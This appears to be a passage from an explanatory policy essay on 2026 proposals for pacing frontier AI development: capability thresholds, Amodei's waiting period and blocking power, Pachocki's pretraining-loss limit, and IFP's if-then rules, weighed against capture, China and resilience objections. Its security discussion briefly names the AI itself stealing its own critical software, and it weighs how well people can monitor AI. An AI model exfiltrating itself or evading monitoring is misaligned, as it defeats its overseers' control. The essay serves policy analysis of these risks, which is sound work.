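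Threshold Two is much harder to measure. AI crosses it by becoming able to improve rapidly to catastrophic capabilities with little computing power and little human help. Clymer and colleagues define each part:

- "Rapidly" means within about a year.
- "Catastrophic" means enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people.
- "Little computing power" means less than 100 times what leading developers use for training.
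- "Little human help" means a handful of people with generic technical skills.

The allowance for computing power is generous. If training runs tripled in size every year, they would take more than four years to grow a hundredfold.

By Threshold Two, developers should quickly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risk that emerges from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models they use only internally. Their security should also be strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers, insiders and the AI itself from stealing their critical software.

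The paper proposes no metric for this threshold. A developer might notice that self-improvement had levelled off, but couldn't be confident whether a gradual rise would continue or fade. Someone would have to forecast what the AI could achieve over the next year, and the only conclusive test would be to let it try.

Clymer and colleagues call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". The thresholds work better as deadlines, because most of the protections take more than two years to prepare. A company that started preparing when the paper came out in 2025 would finish in 2027 at the earliest, when Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher. A company that waited to start until it observed Threshold Two would finish years too late.

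### The pacing proposals of 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at launch, including chief executives and chief scientists (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), and later more than 1,300. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were not yet asking anyone to slow down.

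The letter did not specify any conditions for using the tools. In November, Leicht complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that nobody yet knew what pacing meant, and warned that policymakers would turn to a flawed version unless someone worked out a good one first.

The US government has already restricted some models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, because officials judged its capabilities similar to those that led to the restrictions on Anthropic. Governments can act within weeks when they already have the legal power. But when officials compare each new model with the last one they restricted, companies have little idea what will trigger the next restriction or when it will end.

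In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). At the end of November he outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It would require companies to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees.

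Two of Amodei's measures would directly limit development. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if it presented an unacceptable risk to the public, under a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. A company would also have to wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. An agency could make the wait much longer. Amodei opposes stopping development altogether, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

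On the same day, OpenAI's leaders made a different proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*, which argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had already suggested a measure for such limits in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He wants developers to track pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts unseen text before the later stages of training. They would agree not to go below a given loss until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone.

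IFP defines pacing as an if-then rule. Experts would specify which kinds of automated research could pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company exceeded a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power into safety research, defences for society, or applying existing AI. IFP points out that under such a rule, AI could still improve much faster than it does today. It also thinks concrete thresholds could help the two camps compromise, since they disagree partly about whether AI will ever reach those thresholds.

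| Proposal | Condition | Response | Who decides | When the response ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and co-authors | AI reaches capability milestones | Stricter requirements, up to a halt | Governments | When progress slows or protections are adequate |
| Evidence-based policy group | Particular capabilities or demonstrated harms | Left for policymakers to match in advance | Policymakers | Not specified |
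| Clymer and colleagues: Threshold One | AI agents are worth more than half the technical staff | Understand AI development and detect misuse of computing power | Developers | Can ease with strong evidence that the agents are trustworthy |
| Clymer and colleagues: Threshold Two | AI could quickly reach catastrophic capabilities | Warn governments and prevent theft | Developers, with possible new powers for governments | Caution until society can withstand attacks |
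| Amodei: waiting period | A model is significantly more capable | No use in improving future models for 60 to 90 days | An agency | Automatically, unless the agency extends it |
| Amodei: power to block | A model poses an unacceptable risk | Block training, internal use or release | Government | Not specified |
| Pachocki | Loss and other measures reach a shared limit | Don't cross the limit | Developers | When people can understand and monitor AI well enough |
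| IFP | Automated research exceeds a risk threshold | Move resources to safety, defence or use | Government, with advice from companies and experts | When safety work allows the research to continue |

The waiting period has the clearest end, but it expires whether or not anyone has learned anything about the model. Pachocki's limit would end at a milestone, which is a better reason to lift it, but someone would first have to define that milestone. A limit with no end would especially concern skeptics, who may accept a temporary restriction but fear that it will become permanent.

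### Can anyone measure these conditions now?

Pretraining loss is a precise number, which makes it attractive as a trigger. It also shows how quickly a limit can arrive. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of its own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year. Suppose a regulator had set a limit 0.022 below the current level, expecting developers to need a year to reach it. At the new rate they would need

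0.022 / 0.156 ≈ 0.14 years, or about 51 days

The bigger problem is that loss misses much of what makes a model capable. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining, so a limit on loss would not have caught this improvement. Such a limit would also encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

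Companies could also game the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so it would seem weaker than it was. They still think a limit on loss would be better than nothing and could be part of a larger set of rules.

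The waiting period needs a definition of "significantly greater capabilities". Regulators could use a combined benchmark score, but a company might then divide one large improvement into ten small ones, each too small to count as significant. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed the waiting period.

Fortunately, the waiting period doesn't need a very accurate trigger. While a company waits, its research continues at the speed that its previous model allows. If the new model would make research s times as fast, a wait of W days costs about W × (1 − 1/s) days of progress. For a 90-day wait:

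a model that makes research 10% faster: 90 × (1 − 1/1.1) ≈ 8 days

a model that makes research twice as fast: 90 × (1 − 1/2) = 45 days

A false alarm therefore delays the company by about a week, while a model that is a big step towards automating research delays it for much longer. This is very useful when people disagree about how fast AI research will accelerate.

The same property limits how much the measure can delay AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait from January 2027, applied to every improvement, would delay a superhuman AI researcher by a median of about two months, and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Although these estimates are highly uncertain, they suggest that the wait would give evaluators time to examine a model but would not give a legislature time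 to pass a law.

Anthropic has promised to try a voluntary version with a 14-day wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly short. Lifland agrees that the wait should be longer, but he sees value in practising and expects even 14 days to delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if Anthropic keeps to it throughout. He estimates that Anthropic's recent six-week delay to a training run will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research continued.

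The condition for blocking a model is the hardest to measure. Lifland supports the power to block, but thinks disputes over what counts as "unacceptable risk" are unavoidable with current risk assessment. Anthropic's difficulty in deciding whether its own models had crossed its biology threshold supports this view. An agency would face the same ambiguous results and know less about the model, though it would have no commercial interest in the answer.

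### Would limits protect the public or the big companies?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of such rules, especially when they sell a single family of models, but businesses that make many small custom models can't (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

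Cost is a strong argument against requiring tests of every model, but a much weaker one against a waiting period for only the most capable models, which few companies can build. A law could also exempt small developers. But safety advocates worry about small models too, particularly ones that anyone can download and modify, so legislators can't fully satisfy both sides.

Sacks also doubts the companies' motives. In September he called the alarm about AI a political ploy (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). According to Scientific American, other skeptics suspected a business strategy when Anthropic called for a pause shortly after confidentially filing to go public. The suspicion is understandable, but a company that mainly wanted protection would probably ask for the opposite of some of what Amodei proposes. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier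 Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his view that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that complying with AI regulation shouldn't protect a company from liability.

Antitrust law is a more serious obstacle to voluntary limits. If competitors agree to slow down together, they may be restricting competition illegally, whatever their reasons. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a partisan opinion piece, accuses the companies of wanting to suspend antitrust law so that they can "form a cartel". This accusation is an argument for limits set by government, because companies don't have to agree on anything if a law imposes the same wait on every developer. Pachocki's shared limits would be more open to the objection, because developers would adopt them without a law.

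A law would also solve a coordination problem that the companies can't. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing view among AI developers that progress may soon need to slow, but that a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to its rivals. In September, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) found that Trump and Congress were in no hurry to act. VandeHei and Allen reported that no new laws had passed eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, although the companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

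### What if other countries don't slow down?

American limits wouldn't bind Chinese developers, so how long the US can safely slow down alone depends on the length of its lead. Amodei insists that authoritarian states mustn't build powerful AI first. He wants to keep export controls on advanced chips and to work with China on safety. Mowshowitz agrees with him that the US has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and that the US has other ways to slow China down.

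Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he thinks the US should resume research, but as slowly as it could without losing.

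The two views suit limits of different lengths. A delay of a few months doesn't give up the lead if the lead is longer than that, so the objection about China doesn't defeat Amodei's waiting period. Lifland accepts that the objection is much stronger against a unilateral pause of several years. His plan includes a condition for lifting the pause, but applying it requires judging whether China's leaders are negotiating in good faith, which may be harder than measuring any AI system.

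### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor object to limits meant to keep superintelligence out of the wrong hands. They argue that letting only a few companies build advanced AI concentrates power and means that a flaw in one widely used model can affect everyone who depends on it. They would rather spread AI widely and strengthen society's defences, for instance by protecting computer systems and monitoring for disease outbreaks.

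Their argument is persuasive about licensing and restrictions on who may use a model. It applies less well to the waiting period, during which a company could still sell its new model to the public but not use it in its own research. That might even narrow the gap between what AI companies and everyone else can use. The rule would have to cover customers who do frontier AI research, or a competitor could buy access.

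Resilience also works better against some dangers than others. Better defences can protect a hospital from an AI-assisted cyberattack, but they do little to help a company's staff understand research that AI is doing too quickly for them to check. Narayanan seems to recognise this, since he considers full self-improvement a promising target for regulation. Amodei's waiting period also targets full self-improvement, so the two may agree more on this measure than on superintelligence.

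### Measures that make sense either way

Governments can do a great deal before anyone settles which premise is right. IFP proposes five criteria for policies to adopt now. Each policy should:

- focus on AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research never becomes dangerous
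- avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage
- avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies

IFP doesn't think the present level of automation justifies limits, but it makes 23 recommendations for preparing. One is to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main office for testing AI, at least $84 million a year. IFP has previously called for the center to have 184 staff, some of whom would work inside AI companies. Such an office would help judge almost any condition in the table and would be well placed to notice if AI progress stalled.

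Other recommendations concern verification, the technology for checking that a company or country is keeping an agreement. IFP suggests prize competitions and a data centre that outsiders can fully verify. Nobody can build verification technology in the few weeks after a warning, and without it a treaty with China might be impossible to enforce. Better protection against cyberattacks and pandemics is even easier to justify, because hackers and viruses are already dangerous without AI.

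Some of the 23 recommendations are less neutral than others because they depend on views about competition that the two camps don't share. IFP wants more electricity and easier construction for data centres, to extend the American lead and give the US more time to manage the risks. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion may think more data centres would bring it sooner. Tighter chip controls could also extend the lead but make cooperation with China harder.

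The waiting period in Amodei's plan meets these criteria fairly well, since it is a small burden when AI isn't speeding up research much and leaves companies free to sell their models. It satisfies the fourth criterion within the US, but not between countries. The plan's power to block models does worse on the fifth, because a government could use it to punish a company it disliked. A defined process, published reasons and a right of appeal would reduce that danger but not remove it.

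### When should a government wait for a trigger?

The choice between waiting and acting now depends on how much the limit costs compared with the harm it would prevent. Take the earlier example, in which a premise fails in 5 of 100 cases, and a warning sign catches 4 of the failures but also gives 19 false alarms. Suppose a limit costs C each time a government uses it, and prevents an expected harm of H if the premise fails. Across the 100 cases:

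acting at once costs 100C

waiting for the sign costs 23C + H

Waiting is better if C is more than 1/77 of H, or about 1.3%. If the response always came too late to help, the loss from waiting would be 23C + 5H, and waiting would be better only if C were more than 5/77 of H, or about 6.5%.

These numbers are invented, but they show why people who take catastrophe seriously find it hard to wait. Almost any economic cost is less than 1.3% of the harm from a catastrophe that kills tens of millions of people. To justify waiting, a skeptic needs to argue that H is small, that the limit wouldn't work, or that the limit would itself be seriously dangerous. For example, if a long unilateral pause had a 2% chance of causing an equally bad outcome by giving a reckless competitor the lead, that risk alone would make it better to wait for the sign.

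It is therefore reasonable to wait for a trigger before imposing a long halt on training, as long as evaluators can detect the trigger early and the government can act within weeks. Neither is currently true of Threshold Two. Waiting is clearly worse for anything that takes years to build, such as security against well-resourced thieves, and for measurement, because a government that hasn't placed evaluators inside companies may never learn that the trigger has been met.

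Legislators can also pass a law before they need to use it. If Congress began work on Amodei's plan when he published it and took 23 months, as California did with its two bills, the law would take effect in late October 2028. If Congress waited for a clear warning, the 23 months would start only then. Transformer made this case for creating a legal framework early in 2024, but warned that nobody yet knew enough to write specific tripwires into law.

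That warning is still right about Threshold Two and about "unacceptable risk", which nobody can yet define well enough for a statute. The waiting period is different, because a poorly chosen threshold would delay a company by only days if the new model added little to its research. Congress could enact it now, let an agency revise the definition of a significantly more capable model, and have the law expire after three years unless legislators renew it. Legislators could then look at how much each wait had delayed research. Almost no delay would support the skeptics, while delays of a month or more would mean that AI was speeding up research substantially.
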